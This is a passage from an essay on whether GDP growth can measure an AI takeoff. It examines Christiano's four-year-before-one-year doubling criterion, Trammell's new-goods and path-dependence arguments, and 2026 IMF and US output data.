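Data centres have the opposite effect, because their construction counts as output before they are used. If world spending on data centres rose from 1% to 3% of output in a year, and other spending did not fall, construction could raise growth by about two percentage points even if the buildings were still empty.

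Falling quality-adjusted chip prices make this effect larger. If companies spend the same amount on chips each year but the price of a given amount of computing power halves, real investment in chips doubles. An AI boom could therefore speed up measured growth long before AI changed how people worked. Even if the investment turned out to be a mistake, the output recorded during construction would stay in the statistics, and a four-year doubling that depended on it would still meet the criterion.

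GDP also doesn't subtract the cost of replacing equipment as it wears out or becomes obsolete. Whelan finds that the average depreciation rate of American capital rose from 5.8% in 1960 to 7.0% in 1997, partly because businesses bought more short-lived equipment such as computers. If chips lasted only a few years, an economy with many data centres would have to spend much of its output replacing them. Net output, which subtracts depreciation, would better measure what was left for people to use.

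### Adding up countries

Measured world output also depends on how statisticians convert each country's GDP into a common currency. Purchasing power parity (PPP) adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, such as cheaper haircuts in India, so it gives those countries more weight than market exchange rates do.

The choice between market exchange rates and PPP didn't matter much for growth of 3%, but it could matter in a takeoff that began in one rich country. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output at market exchange rates and about 15% at PPP. Suppose American output grew by 50% a year for four years while the rest of the world grew by 3%, and the original prices and exchange rates were used throughout.

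| Conversion | World output at the start | World output after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates | 100 | 211 |
| PPP | 100 | 172 |

If world output doubled over four years at market exchange rates but not at purchasing power parity (PPP), and then doubled within a year by both measures, takeoff would be slow by the first measure and fast by the second.

PPP conversion is better for comparing how much people can consume, while market exchange rates better reflect what a country can spend on imported chips. But a calculation with market rates has to hold them fixed, as this one does. Otherwise a rise in the dollar could change measured world output even if every country produced the same as the year before.

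## Why new goods can hide an explosion in technology

The problems with output described so far come from missing data or from prices that jump between measurements. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argued that real output has a deeper fault that would remain even if statisticians could observe every price and quantity at every moment. He developed the argument in his August 2026 essay on technology paths. He thinks general-purpose robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse, because people will start buying different things.

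### When one number can measure abundance

Growth in chained output is roughly the average of each good's growth, weighted by spending. According to Trammell, this average reliably measures how well off people are only if everyone has the same homothetic preferences, meaning that people split their spending among goods in the same proportions however rich they become.

In that case, there is a function U that ranks every bundle of goods x by people's preferences, with U(kx) = kU(x) for any number k, so twice as much of everything scores twice as high. People buy each good until the last dollar spent on it brings the same benefit as a dollar spent on anything else. Prices therefore reflect how much people value a little more of each good, and the weighted average of growth rates equals the growth of U. Since U depends only on what people consume now, the economy's past path does not affect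 its value.

Real preferences aren't like this, since a starving person spends almost all their money on food and a billionaire spends almost none. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagined an economy whose only good is horses. Going from five horses to ten doubles consumption, and an infinite number of horses makes consumption infinite. But someone with unlimited horses could still be worse off than a middle-class American today, whose consumption is finite.

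Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, give the example of Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, who died of an infection in 1836. They estimate that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure it today (quoted in Faster, Please!, *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*). No amount of the goods that existed in 1836 could have made up for the lack of antibiotics.

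### Food and string quartets

Trammell's simplest example starts with an economy that produces only food, with output growing 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose output eventually grows at 1% a year. People can get only so much satisfaction from either good in a day. As food becomes abundant, people value extra food less, its relative price falls, and they spend a growing share of their money on music.

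When people spend half their money on each good, output grows by 3% a year. When they spend three-quarters of it on quartets, growth is 2%, and it keeps falling towards 1%. Yet nobody is worse off, because people have as much food as they would have had without the quartets, and music as well. If the quartets held average growth to 3% over fifty years, output would be 4.4 times its starting level. Without them, it would be 11.5 times that level, so the world without music would appear more than twice as rich.

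If the quartets later disappear, measured output falls further. People then have the same food as in a world that never had quartets, but their measured output is lower because they once had the music.

### Why the order of events matters

Trammell asked Epoch AI to imagine two histories of the United States that are identical in 1950 and in 2025. In one of them, the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. He said that unless everyone has the same homothetic preferences and never changes them, any figure for total growth could result from some history with the same start and end, even with perfect measurement.

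As an illustration (not Trammell's), suppose people's satisfaction is ln F + Q, where F is the quantity of food and Q the quantity of quartets. They then spend Q dollars on quartets for every dollar on food. The economy starts with one unit of each good and ends with 16 units of food and three of quartets, but the two increases can come in either order.

| | Food increases first | Quartets increase first |
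|---|---|---|
| Effect of 16 times as much food | Output × 4 | Output × 2 |
| Effect of three times as many quartets | Output × 2 | Output × 2 |
| Total growth in output | × 8 | × 4 |

If food increases first, it makes up half of spending throughout the increase, so output rises by a factor of 16^½, or 4. If quartets increase first, food's share of spending has fallen to a quarter by the time food increases, so output rises by a factor of only 16^¼, or 2. The two economies end with the same goods, but output has doubled three times in one and twice in the other. The same inventions could therefore produce a four-year doubling if they arrive in one order but not in another.

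Trammell says this means that real GDP isn't a quantity. Anson Ho, who interviewed him for Epoch AI, replied that physicists call work a quantity even though it depends on the path taken. Ho is right that a path-dependent measure can be called a quantity, but we can't use it to judge which of two economies has come further unless we also know how each got there.

### Every good becomes free, and growth stays the same

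In a more extreme model, every good eventually becomes free but measured growth never changes. Trammell compares this to books. Digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* are already free and unlimited, so people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

In the model, good n becomes free at time n. At any earlier time t, each unit of resources produces 1/(n − t) units of the good, which rises to infinity as t approaches n. People can get at most one unit of satisfaction from each good, however much they consume. They take as much as they want of the free goods and spend their whole budget on goods that will become free within the next unit of time, because the rest are too expensive.

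Let i = n − t, the time left until a good becomes free. Trammell finds that the good's share of spending is −4i ln i and that its quantity grows at a rate of −1/(i ln i). Multiplying the two and adding up across all the goods people pay for gives the growth of output:

∫₀¹ (−4i ln i) × (−1/(i ln i)) di = ∫₀¹ 4 di = 4

Growth is therefore always 400% per unit of time, or about 4% a year if the unit is a century. The quantity of a good grows extremely fast when the good is about to become free, and also when people have only just started buying it, because it starts from almost nothing. But goods at either stage make up a tiny share of spending.

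Trammell tentatively guesses that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. He cites work by the economist James Bessen showing that several important kinds of goods took up a rising share of spending as they became more abundant, then a falling share once people had nearly enough of them. Horii (2023) also tries to explain stable GDP growth in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, using a model in which a constant number of new goods appears in each period.

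Total satisfaction in the model rises by one unit per unit of time, which is steady progress rather than an explosion. If AI sped everything up so that goods became free twice as quickly, measured growth would double to 800%. To hide an acceleration, AI would have to change which goods improve and how quickly, as well as speeding up progress in general.

### An AI boom that disappears from the figures

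Trammell's 2025 post gives an example in which AI does that. At first there is one good, and its output grows 2% a year. Then a technological advance automates all production and makes a second good possible. People already have as much of the first good as they want at the going price, so they use all the extra capacity to make the second.

| Period | Productivity growth, old good | Productivity growth, new good | GDP growth | GDP growth without the new good |
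|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 2% | – | 2% | 2% |
| First 14 years after automation | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| After that | 100% | 0% | 1.5% | 100% |

After 14 years, people spend only 1/67 of their money on the old good, so the yearly doubling of its quantity adds just 100%/67, or about 1.5 percentage points, to GDP growth. Everyone is much better off than they would have been without the new good.

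The invention also changes the result of the doubling criterion. Without the new good, the first one-year doubling follows 14 years of 30% growth, so takeoff is slow. With the new good, output never doubles within a year, so the criterion doesn't classify takeoff as either slow or fast.

Here the new good is at first just expensive enough that nobody buys it, so a GDP-B survey would find no hidden benefit. This differs from the usual problem of measuring new goods, which arises when people would have paid more for a good than its price when it first went on sale. Trammell thinks statisticians could in principle also value home cooking or better weather, but that wouldn't help here.

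This effect also differs from the bottlenecks in most growth models, which come from work that only people can do. In Trammell's example, machines can make everything, but people come to want a new good whose production isn't growing, and more of the old good can't replace it.

### Would AI really have this effect?

A commenter on the post argued that the slowdown in the example has little to do with AI. If the second good had always been possible but had cost too much, people would have started buying it anyway once they were rich enough. Past growth includes many shifts of that kind, so it should be a reasonable guide to the future. Trammell replied that the timing might not be a coincidence, because the technology that automates existing production could also make the new goods possible. He added that an economy growing by 30% a year soon becomes thousands of times larger, and the shift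 to slower-growing goods only has to happen at some point during that growth.

The commenter could think of only contrived products that would be impossible to make without full automation, even given unlimited time. He also expected some people to want things without limit, such as computers the size of Jupiter or the exploration of other galaxies. If these people control enough of the world's spending, and production of what they want can grow quickly, output can too. This seems to me the most serious objection, because Trammell's examples depend on people losing interest in more of the same goods.

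Trammell said he would be surprised if new goods alone slowed growth by more than automation sped it up. He said new goods could just as easily add to growth by improving faster than the old ones. He wanted to show that the result was possible.

Another commenter thought the slowdown depended on whether people or machines would make the new products. If machines made them, their production should grow quickly and the slowdown wouldn't happen. Trammell pointed to the model in which every good becomes free. In that model, growth accelerates for each good but not for GDP.

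### Why output has tracked prosperity so far

Output has generally been a good guide to prosperity. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) combined consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality into a single index of welfare. The index was highly correlated with GDP per person across countries, although some countries ranked quite differently on the two measures.

Trammell accepts this evidence but shows that the same correlation could appear in a world where more invention always meant slower growth. In his example, the quantity of the first good grows by 5% a year, the second by 5/2%, the third by 5/3%, and so on. A world that invents n goods ends up growing by 5/n% a year. With four goods, growth falls to 1.25%, but people are better off than they would be with only the first good and 5% growth.

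Within any one of these worlds, output and prosperity still rise together. Countries with higher output can afford more of every available good. A bad harvest lowers both output and living standards for a year. Over centuries, people get more of the old goods and some new ones, so output and prosperity both increase. But economists can observe only the history that happened, and they can't tell from these comparisons whether a future with faster growth would be better than one with slower growth.

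Trammell gives two reasons why more variety might slow growth. A fixed number of researchers would have to divide their time among more goods, and producers may learn more slowly while they are making a new good in small quantities. Neither reason applies to every good, since semiconductors have improved much faster than musical performances. He thinks the link between growth and prosperity across possible futures is weak, but he doesn't try to calculate its strength, because people would never agree on how likely each future is.

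### Trammell's odds and the missing verdict

Trammell still takes very fast growth seriously. If robots can make everything, including more robots, growth could eventually depend on how quickly they reproduce. He notes that octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year and thinks robots could probably do much better. He thinks a natural central case for a fully automated world is growth at a million to ten million times today's rate. But he is very uncertain, and gives a 50% chance that peak growth would be between ten times and a trillion times today's rate.

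He also gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply will permanently hold growth back before it has risen more than tenfold. His candidates include natural beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets, and the human touch. Combining this with the one in four chance that growth peaks below that level in a fully automated world gives

1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2

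So Trammell thinks there is about an even chance that growth will peak at no more than ten times its current rate. For world output, that means at most about 30% a year. Even at 30%, output would take 2.6 years to double, so there would be no one-year doubling and the criterion wouldn't classify the takeoff as slow or fast. The chance of this could be somewhat higher than one half, because growth of 50% a year wouldn't produce a one-year doubling either. It could also be lower, because Trammell only counts a peak rate if it lasts until output has grown about tenfold, and a shorter burst of faster growth could still double output in a year.

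Even if a takeoff never counts as slow or fast under this definition, the world could still become almost unrecognisable. After 25 years of 30% annual growth, output would be about 700 times as high. Trammell says he has no idea how people that rich would choose between a greater variety of goods and larger quantities of the same ones.

Some limits on growth would also depend on what the law allowed people to sell. Trammell points out that banning paid human work and the rental of beaches and artefacts would make GDP explode again, though it would leave people worse off. Such a law could therefore produce the one-year doubling required by the criterion.

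His earlier odds were similar. When Epoch AI asked him about the next fifty years, he said growth would more likely than not reach ten times today's rate, and he gave even odds that it would go far beyond that. He thought new goods might keep measured growth fairly low for a while even as the world changed remarkably, but that it would be "pretty weird" if they kept it near today's rate indefinitely.

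### What to measure instead

The choice of measure could affect policy. In 2025, Trammell suggested passing laws in advance that would take effect when economic data crossed a threshold. One such law would expand a basic income once owners of capital receive 80% of all income. In his example of the disappearing boom, a law triggered by a one-year doubling of GDP would never take effect.

He doesn't think any single measure can replace GDP, but he suggests using energy use to track how quickly humanity is using up the resources of the universe. Christiano's criterion could easily be adapted by asking whether energy use doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. The answer wouldn't depend on people's preferences or the prices of new goods. But better chips and algorithms can make AI far more capable without using more energy, so this test could miss much of a takeoff driven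 by software.

To track how well off people are, Trammell and Jones propose using the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. People should pay more to stay alive when their lives are better, but also when an extra dollar matters less to them. Interest rates help to separate these effects, giving the formula

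growth of lifetime utility = growth of the value of a statistical life + rate of time preference − interest rate

Lifetime utility can be measured by how much people value their lives. This measure counts new goods that make people value their lives more, even if those goods add little to GDP. By this measure, the lifetime utility of Americans has risen more than fivefold since 1940, while conventional methods suggest it has roughly doubled.

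However, the result is very sensitive to the interest rate. If the right rate is four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even in one of the baseline calculations, it fell by 0.5% a year between 1980 and 2024, while personal computers and the internet spread. People might also value their lives more for reasons unrelated to living standards, such as losing their belief in heaven. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* calls the measure a useful exercise but says it is unlikely to replace GDP soon. The measure would be especially hard to use for takeoff, because a small error in any of its three inputs could affect the result more than a year of real change.

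Trammell tentatively accepts that GDP growth may be a reasonable guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, if people's spending roughly reflects what they pay attention to. GDP's dependence on the order of events may not matter here, since the order can also affect how dramatic a change feels. This supports using output to predict when people will become alarmed about AI, which was part of Christiano's original argument. But spending is a poor guide to attention when a service, such as an AI assistant, is free.

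## What output statistics have shown as AI improved

World output has grown at an ordinary pace while AI has improved very quickly. In the two years after ChatGPT's release, the price of using a model as capable as its first one fell more than 280-fold. World growth averaged 3.5% a year over 2024 and 2025, according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026), and the IMF expects 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. If those forecasts are right, world output will grow by about 14% over the four years, compared with 100% in a four-year doubling.

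Forecasters have had little reason to revise their expectations. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) projected that world output would grow 3.2% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026. Growth in 2025 was 0.3 percentage points higher than projected, and a year later the forecast for 2026 is still 3.1%.

### An AI boom during an oil shock

The 2026 figure reflects two large changes that partly cancelled out. A war in the Middle East pushed up the price of oil, while companies spent heavily on AI. ABC News reported that the IMF assumed in its forecasts that oil prices would rise nearly 41% this year. IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva called investment in AI infrastructure a key factor in keeping world growth near 3%, according to KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026).

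Her colleague Petya Koeva Brooks estimated that growth would have fallen to 2.5% if countries and companies had not drawn on oil reserves, found other suppliers and cut their demand. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) gives no similar estimate for AI. But even if AI investment added 0.6 points to growth, as she estimated those measures did, its effect would have to be more than 25 times larger for world output to double in four years.

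Faster growth in 2027 won't be good evidence of an AI takeoff either. The IMF expects Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by about 16% each in 2026, and the economies of the Middle East and Central Asia as a group to grow by 6.3% in 2027. Much of that growth would be recovery, as Libya's doubling was in 2012.

Some countries show a much larger effect. The IMF expects Taiwan's economy to grow by 10.7% this year, according to Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026). At that rate it would double in under seven years. Taiwan and South Korea supply almost two-thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware. Like Guyana, Taiwan is a small economy selling a suddenly valuable product to the rest of the world. It makes up about 1% of world output, so its boom adds roughly a tenth of a percentage point to world growth.

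### American growth and productivity

The United States is a more important case, because most of the leading AI companies are there. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 4.3%. Output grew by about 1.1% in the quarter, which would compound to 4.3% if the same pace continued for a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 4.4% every quarter, and doubling in one year requires 19%.

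Quarterly growth is also very noisy. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts annualised growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. Over the four quarters to September 2026, annualised growth was 0.2%, 2.5%, 2.2% and 4.3%, or 2.3% for the year as a whole. The IMF forecasts the same rate for 2026 and 2027.

Statisticians revise quarterly growth figures by more than many economists expect AI to contribute. They first put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.5% and later at 2.2%. Harford mentions an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI might add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth over the next few years. Nobody could detect an effect that small in quarterly data. Harford also mentions that the investment firm ARK Invest considers 7% growth plausible, which would be hard to miss if it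 lasted a few years.

American growth is closer to the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, which starts with income per person growing by 2%. The faster one starts at 4.2%. GATE's default simulation, with world growth of 23% in 2027, is much further from the American figure.

Productivity, measured as output per hour, has grown by 2.2% a year in American businesses outside farming since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). An hour's work now produces about 5% more than it would have at the old growth rate. AI may explain some of this, but the period began almost three years before ChatGPT came out. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew by 2.1%, slightly below the average since 2019. That figure came out before the latest upward revision to GDP, so statisticians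 may raise it.

Labour's share of business output was 53% in the same release, the lowest since records began in 1947. Growth models predict that this share will fall when machines take over work, but it had already been falling for much of this century before ChatGPT. Other figures don't suggest that companies are rapidly replacing workers. Total hours rose slightly in the third quarter, and layoffs in September were little changed.

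### How AI spending reaches GDP

American spending has recently grown much faster than American output. In the second quarter of 2026, consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew at an annual rate of 4.6%, but GDP grew by only 2.2%. Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026) breaks the growth down:

| Part of GDP | Contribution to growth (percentage points) |
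|---|---|
| Consumer spending | 2.5 |
| Investment | 0.8 |
| Exports | 0.5 |
| Government spending | slightly negative |
| Total GDP growth | 2.2 |

The first three add up to 3.8 points, so imports must have subtracted about 1.5. Imports include far more than AI equipment, but it is a large and growing part of them.

*US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports a first estimate that US investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in that quarter. If this equipment makes up 2% of GDP, buying it would add about 0.75 points to US growth before subtracting imports. If companies import three-quarters of it, the net addition would be less than 0.2 points. The world as a whole has no imports to subtract, but the American economy is only about a quarter of world output, so the same purchases would also add about 0.2 points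 to world growth.

Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies buy the same amount of equipment next year as this year, those purchases add nothing to growth, however large they are. In one IMF scenario, AI disappoints, companies cut their spending, American shares lose 20% of their value, and world growth is 1.1% below the main forecast by 2028.

Revised price data can also change measured growth, even when statisticians find no additional sales. The second estimate of US third-quarter growth was 4.3%, up from 3.4%, partly because of higher investment. According to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), software led that revision, mainly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised its software prices. A second measure of the economy, based on what people and companies earn, grew by a similar 4.4%. But statisticians adjust it for inflation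 with the same overall price index as GDP, so it isn't an independent check on the new software prices.

AI may also have increased sales between businesses. Gross output, which includes goods and services that other firms use up, grew by 5% in the second quarter, more than twice as fast as GDP. This would happen if companies bought many more AI services but didn't yet produce much more for their own customers. It would also happen if they bought more of anything else, and the figures don't show how much of the increase came from AI.

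### The productivity J-curve

The IMF says that companies are investing in chips, data centres and power before productivity has improved widely, and that whether AI demand will lead to faster productivity growth "remains to be seen". This delay could be normal. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a major new technology at first makes productivity look worse than it is, and later makes it look better than it is.

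To benefit from a technology like AI, a company has to retrain its staff, reorganise its data and redesign how people work. National accountants count computers and software as investment but miss most of this other work. Suppose a company has 100 employees who produce 100 units a year, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI. Measured output falls to 90 while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten employees are producing something valuable that the statistics leave out.

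When the project ends, everyone returns to ordinary work and the company produces 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28%, from 90 to 115, although the company is only 15% more productive than it was before the project. On a graph, the small fall followed by the larger rise looks like the letter J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that a broad measure of American productivity would have been almost 16% higher by the end of 2017 if it had included the hidden investment that went with computers and software.

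AI probably requires a lot of this work because it is still unreliable. Harford cites an essay by the economist Luis Garicano on the "O-ring" effect, named after the small part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. An AI system might write well for weeks and then make a mistake that ends someone's career. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 20-step job without an error only 82% of the time. Until AI becomes more reliable, a business has to pay people to check its work or find a way to limit the damage from mistakes.

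The J-curve could hide a modest acceleration in growth, but not a takeoff. Unrecorded investment has to rise by about 1% of output every year to conceal one percentage point of annual growth. In a $30 trillion economy, that means about $300 billion in the first year and $600 billion in the second. Unrecorded investment would have to reach about 44% of everything the economy produced to make a four-year doubling look like 3% annual growth.

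Unrecorded investment in reorganisation could still change the result of the doubling criterion in a close case. If actual output doubled over four years, but businesses were spending a tenth of it on unrecorded reorganisation by the end, measured output would rise by only 80%. Once the reorganisation ended, measured output would grow faster than actual output. Both errors make a takeoff look more abrupt than it is.

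The J-curve also makes it easy to explain away disappointing results, since someone can always say the gains are still to come. Harford points out that an economist in the late 1960s could have made a good case for much faster growth, because more people were going to university, the growing population was producing more potential inventors, and computers were already helping engineers design better computers. American growth instead slumped after 1970.

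### What AI revenue could reveal

Even if AI output were already growing fast enough for a takeoff, GDP might not show it for several years. The next table adds human and AI output together, as described earlier. AI output starts at $100 billion in a world economy of about $100 trillion, and human output is assumed to grow by 3% a year.

| Year | World growth if AI output doubles every year | If it triples | If it quadruples |
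|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 3.7% | 7.8% | 19% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 16% | 58% |

As before, tripling leads to a slow takeoff, quadrupling to a fast one, and doubling to neither. World growth in the first year is almost the same in all three cases, and in the second year an oil shock or a good harvest could easily hide the difference. World growth of 3.1% to 3.5% is therefore very weak evidence of which path AI is on.

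AI companies' revenue seems like a better guide because it can triple long before GDP responds, though the published figures can overstate sales. Private companies often give journalists unaudited figures for annualised revenue, usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. If monthly sales rise steadily from $1 billion to $3 billion over a year, annualised revenue at the end is $36 billion, although the company has sold only about $23 billion of services that year. Adding companies' revenues together can also count the same money twice, since an AI developer may pay much of its revenue to a cloud company that reports it again.

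Revenue can overstate what AI adds to output. Christiano thought in 2021 that AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars of revenue a year just by attracting money that technology companies already spent on research and development. If customers buy AI instead of something else, AI revenue rises but total output may not.

Revenue can also understate AI's contribution. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky points out that when several companies sell coding assistants, competition may keep their earnings far below the value they create, and this might not change much as the assistants improve. Falling prices have a similar effect, because customers can get much more work done for the same money. AI that a developer uses only for its own research brings in no revenue at all.

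The biggest problem is that the threshold depends on growth continuing. Starting from $100 billion, AI output would have to triple every year for about six and a half years to match human output. A new product can easily triple its sales while it spreads from a few customers to many, then slow down once most of them have it. Christiano expected revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, to start below $10 million a year and then double annually, with some jumps depending on when OpenAI released new versions. Even if accurate, such a forecast wouldn't show whether total AI output would triple or quadruple years later, when it was large enough to matter.

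### The predictions of 2021

Christiano told Yudkowsky in 2021 what he expected the world to look like when things were getting "crazy". Some of it has happened:

| What Christiano described | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google spends hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research | Not established |
| Chip manufacturing expands massively, and buyers bid up the price of inputs | Largely happening |
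| High company valuations help to finance AI with a significant share of world output | Partly happening |
| AI revenue is probably in the trillions | Not happening |
| World output grows by 10% in a year | Not happening |

The first marker is hard to judge because companies use the same data centres to serve customers, train models and automate research, and national investment statistics don't separate these uses. A large investment in chips might mean that AI is about to take over AI research, or only that many people want to use chatbots.

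The second has the best support. Taiwan's growth reflects enormous demand for chips, and the IMF says AI spending is pushing up prices. Christiano seems to have underestimated that demand in one respect. He predicted that Nvidia would lose ground to other companies that benefited from AI, as competitors forced down its high prices, but it became the world's most valuable company.

He expected spending to reach trillions of dollars shortly before AI transformed the world. At the time, he thought the world spent about $100 billion a year on hardware research and $10 billion on AI research. Spending hasn't reached trillions, but this doesn't show that he was wrong, because he gave no date. A forecast of a takeoff in the 2030s doesn't require that level of spending in 2026.

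Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing on trend until the world ended. He remembered the trend as 5% a year, and Christiano corrected him to 3–4%. Growth has since matched Yudkowsky's forecast, but he was less clear about investment. He said AI investment would rise rapidly mainly if AI could earn huge profits without regulators stopping it, as Bitcoin had. The current boom could fit that exception, since coding assistants and chatbots are lightly regulated. He also conceded that hundreds of billions of dollars of spending could raise world output by a similar amount, which is well under 1% of the total. His view is therefore largely consistent with data centres propping up growth at around 3%.

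He also allowed that AI could become fairly important before anything catastrophic happened. If the world lasted until 2035, he could imagine neural networks being as common then as computers were in 1995 or 2005. When Christiano asked, he said he would be only mildly surprised if AI was a pretty big deal in ten years but there was still no AGI.

The record so far gives little reason to prefer Yudkowsky's view or Christiano's. Yudkowsky said that both of them were likely to predict the next few years by extending straight lines. If ordinary world growth up to 2026 had a 98% chance on Yudkowsky's view and a 90% chance on Christiano's, someone who had considered the two views equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's a probability of about 52%. Growth of 10% caused by AI would be much stronger evidence for Christiano's view, as Yudkowsky accepted.

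Ordinary growth matters more for people who expect a takeoff soon. If the IMF's growth forecast for 2027 is right, and world output first doubles within a year in 2031, the takeoff will count as slow only if output grows by an average of about 25% a year from 2028 to 2030.

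## How economists and safety researchers have used, changed or dropped the criterion

Christiano's criterion caught on quickly among people who study AI risk. Metaculus opened its question on the forecast in March 2018, and in 2020 Kokotajlo wrote that the definition had "received a lot of uptake". AI Impacts used the criterion because other definitions didn't make clear what would count as a takeoff. Economists have mostly ignored it, since they usually ask how high growth will go rather than which doubling will come first.

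### A common test for the takeoff debate

In his 2022 Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander presented the criterion as Christiano's summary of his side of the debate and applied it to Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees. About seven million years of evolution separate humans from chimpanzees, out of roughly 500 million since the Cambrian period. The same fraction of the history of AI research, which began in 1955, is about one year. An AI at the level of a chimpanzee probably couldn't double the economy, so if reaching human level took only another year, the takeoff would be fast. Alexander called the comparison forced, but the criterion let him draw a definite conclusion from an analogy that people had been arguing about in general terms.

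Like Yudkowsky, he also stretched the definition, by allowing for output "as measured by AIs" after they had wiped out humanity.

The Metaculus forecast barely moved after the debate, but the median answer in an informal survey of people who followed it moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky). Respondents rated whose side they were on, which covers much more than the order of two doublings.

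Recent work still cites the criterion. Forethought, for example, quotes it in a note to its discussion of automated factories. In its example, factories could double in number every two years if all of them built new factories, but only 75% do, so the total grows by 75% every two years, or about 32% a year, and doubles in about two and a half years. World output growing at that rate would easily double within four years, but the rate would have to triple for output to double in one year.

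The 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* presents Christiano's definition alongside Bostrom's and describes a slow takeoff as continuous rather than discontinuous, but the criterion doesn't test for continuity. If AI output quadruples every year, progress is continuous and the takeoff is still fast. The review also notes that a feedback loop in AI research could run inside laboratories before companies had deployed much of the result. World output would show the resulting acceleration only afterwards, if at all.

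### The word "slow"

In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon, a member of the online forum LessWrong, complains that many people take "slow takeoff" to mean a long wait, as he did himself for a long time. He weakly expects a smooth takeoff to arrive sooner than a sharp one, because each generation of AI helps to produce the next. In a sharp takeoff, nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. He worries that policymakers who hear "slow" will conclude that they have plenty of time.

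*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Christiano's point that a slower takeoff means larger effects earlier, using a graph on which the gradual curve is higher throughout. Davidson avoided the words "slow" and "fast" in his 2023 model.

Raemon would prefer "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". These terms are less likely to mislead people about dates, but they would change what Christiano's forecast means, since a smooth path can fail his test. One commenter objected that "smooth" also misses what matters most, the time between the first AI useful enough to transform the world and AI far better than people at nearly everything. If the second system needs only about three times as much computing power as the first, steady progress could cover the gap in a year. This commenter preferred to define takeoff by what AI can do, without predicting its effect on the economy.

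Another commenter suggested "slow doubling before faster doubling". It is the most accurate of these names, and probably too clumsy to catch on.

A friendlier name wouldn't make the situation safer either. Alexander ends his essay with Raemon's view that a smooth takeoff is potentially more frightening than a sharp one, because nobody could make a careful plan and assume that the world would look much the same by the time they carried it out.

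### Objections to output itself

*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short post, argues that the whole measure is wrong. Its author had gathered that a slow takeoff meant roughly several months of enormous AI-driven growth. Christiano's test requires a doubling over four years, so people had evidently garbled the definition as they passed it on.

The post's argument doesn't depend on that mistake. People who expect governments to keep AI out of housing and medicine don't count ChatGPT as evidence for a slow takeoff, because they never expected such systems to raise GDP. A world with very capable AI tools and ordinary growth therefore has no name. The author thinks it should have one, because rules that keep AI out of house building probably won't keep it out of AI safety research. Researchers could get a lot of help from AI without an economic boom.

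The post discusses which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists. GDP would not have, but the number of people employed as typists would. Similar job counts could show what work AI is taking over, but someone would have to choose the occupations in advance, and no single number would be enough to tell whether the takeoff was slow.

Kokotajlo rejected output as the test because humans might lose control before growth rose, and Trammell rejected it because new goods can keep measured growth low. Others still accept the test but expect Christiano's forecast to be wrong. In one online discussion, a participant was willing to bet against his forecast at two-to-one odds, arguing that AI developers were scaling up their systems much faster than those systems were producing economic value.

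### Growth levels instead of an order of doublings

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 debate, defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever that was profitable. Kokotajlo quotes this definition. Growth is about 3% a year today, so it would rise to about 30%.

Cotra's definition assumes that software is used wherever it would be profitable, so software could qualify while actual growth was still 3%, if businesses were slow to adopt it or governments restricted it. The definition therefore describes the AI itself and leaves out deployment lags, which helps someone who wants to know when dangerous capabilities might arrive. But nobody can tell from national accounts whether software qualifies. They would have to estimate how fast the economy would grow if everyone had already adopted it.

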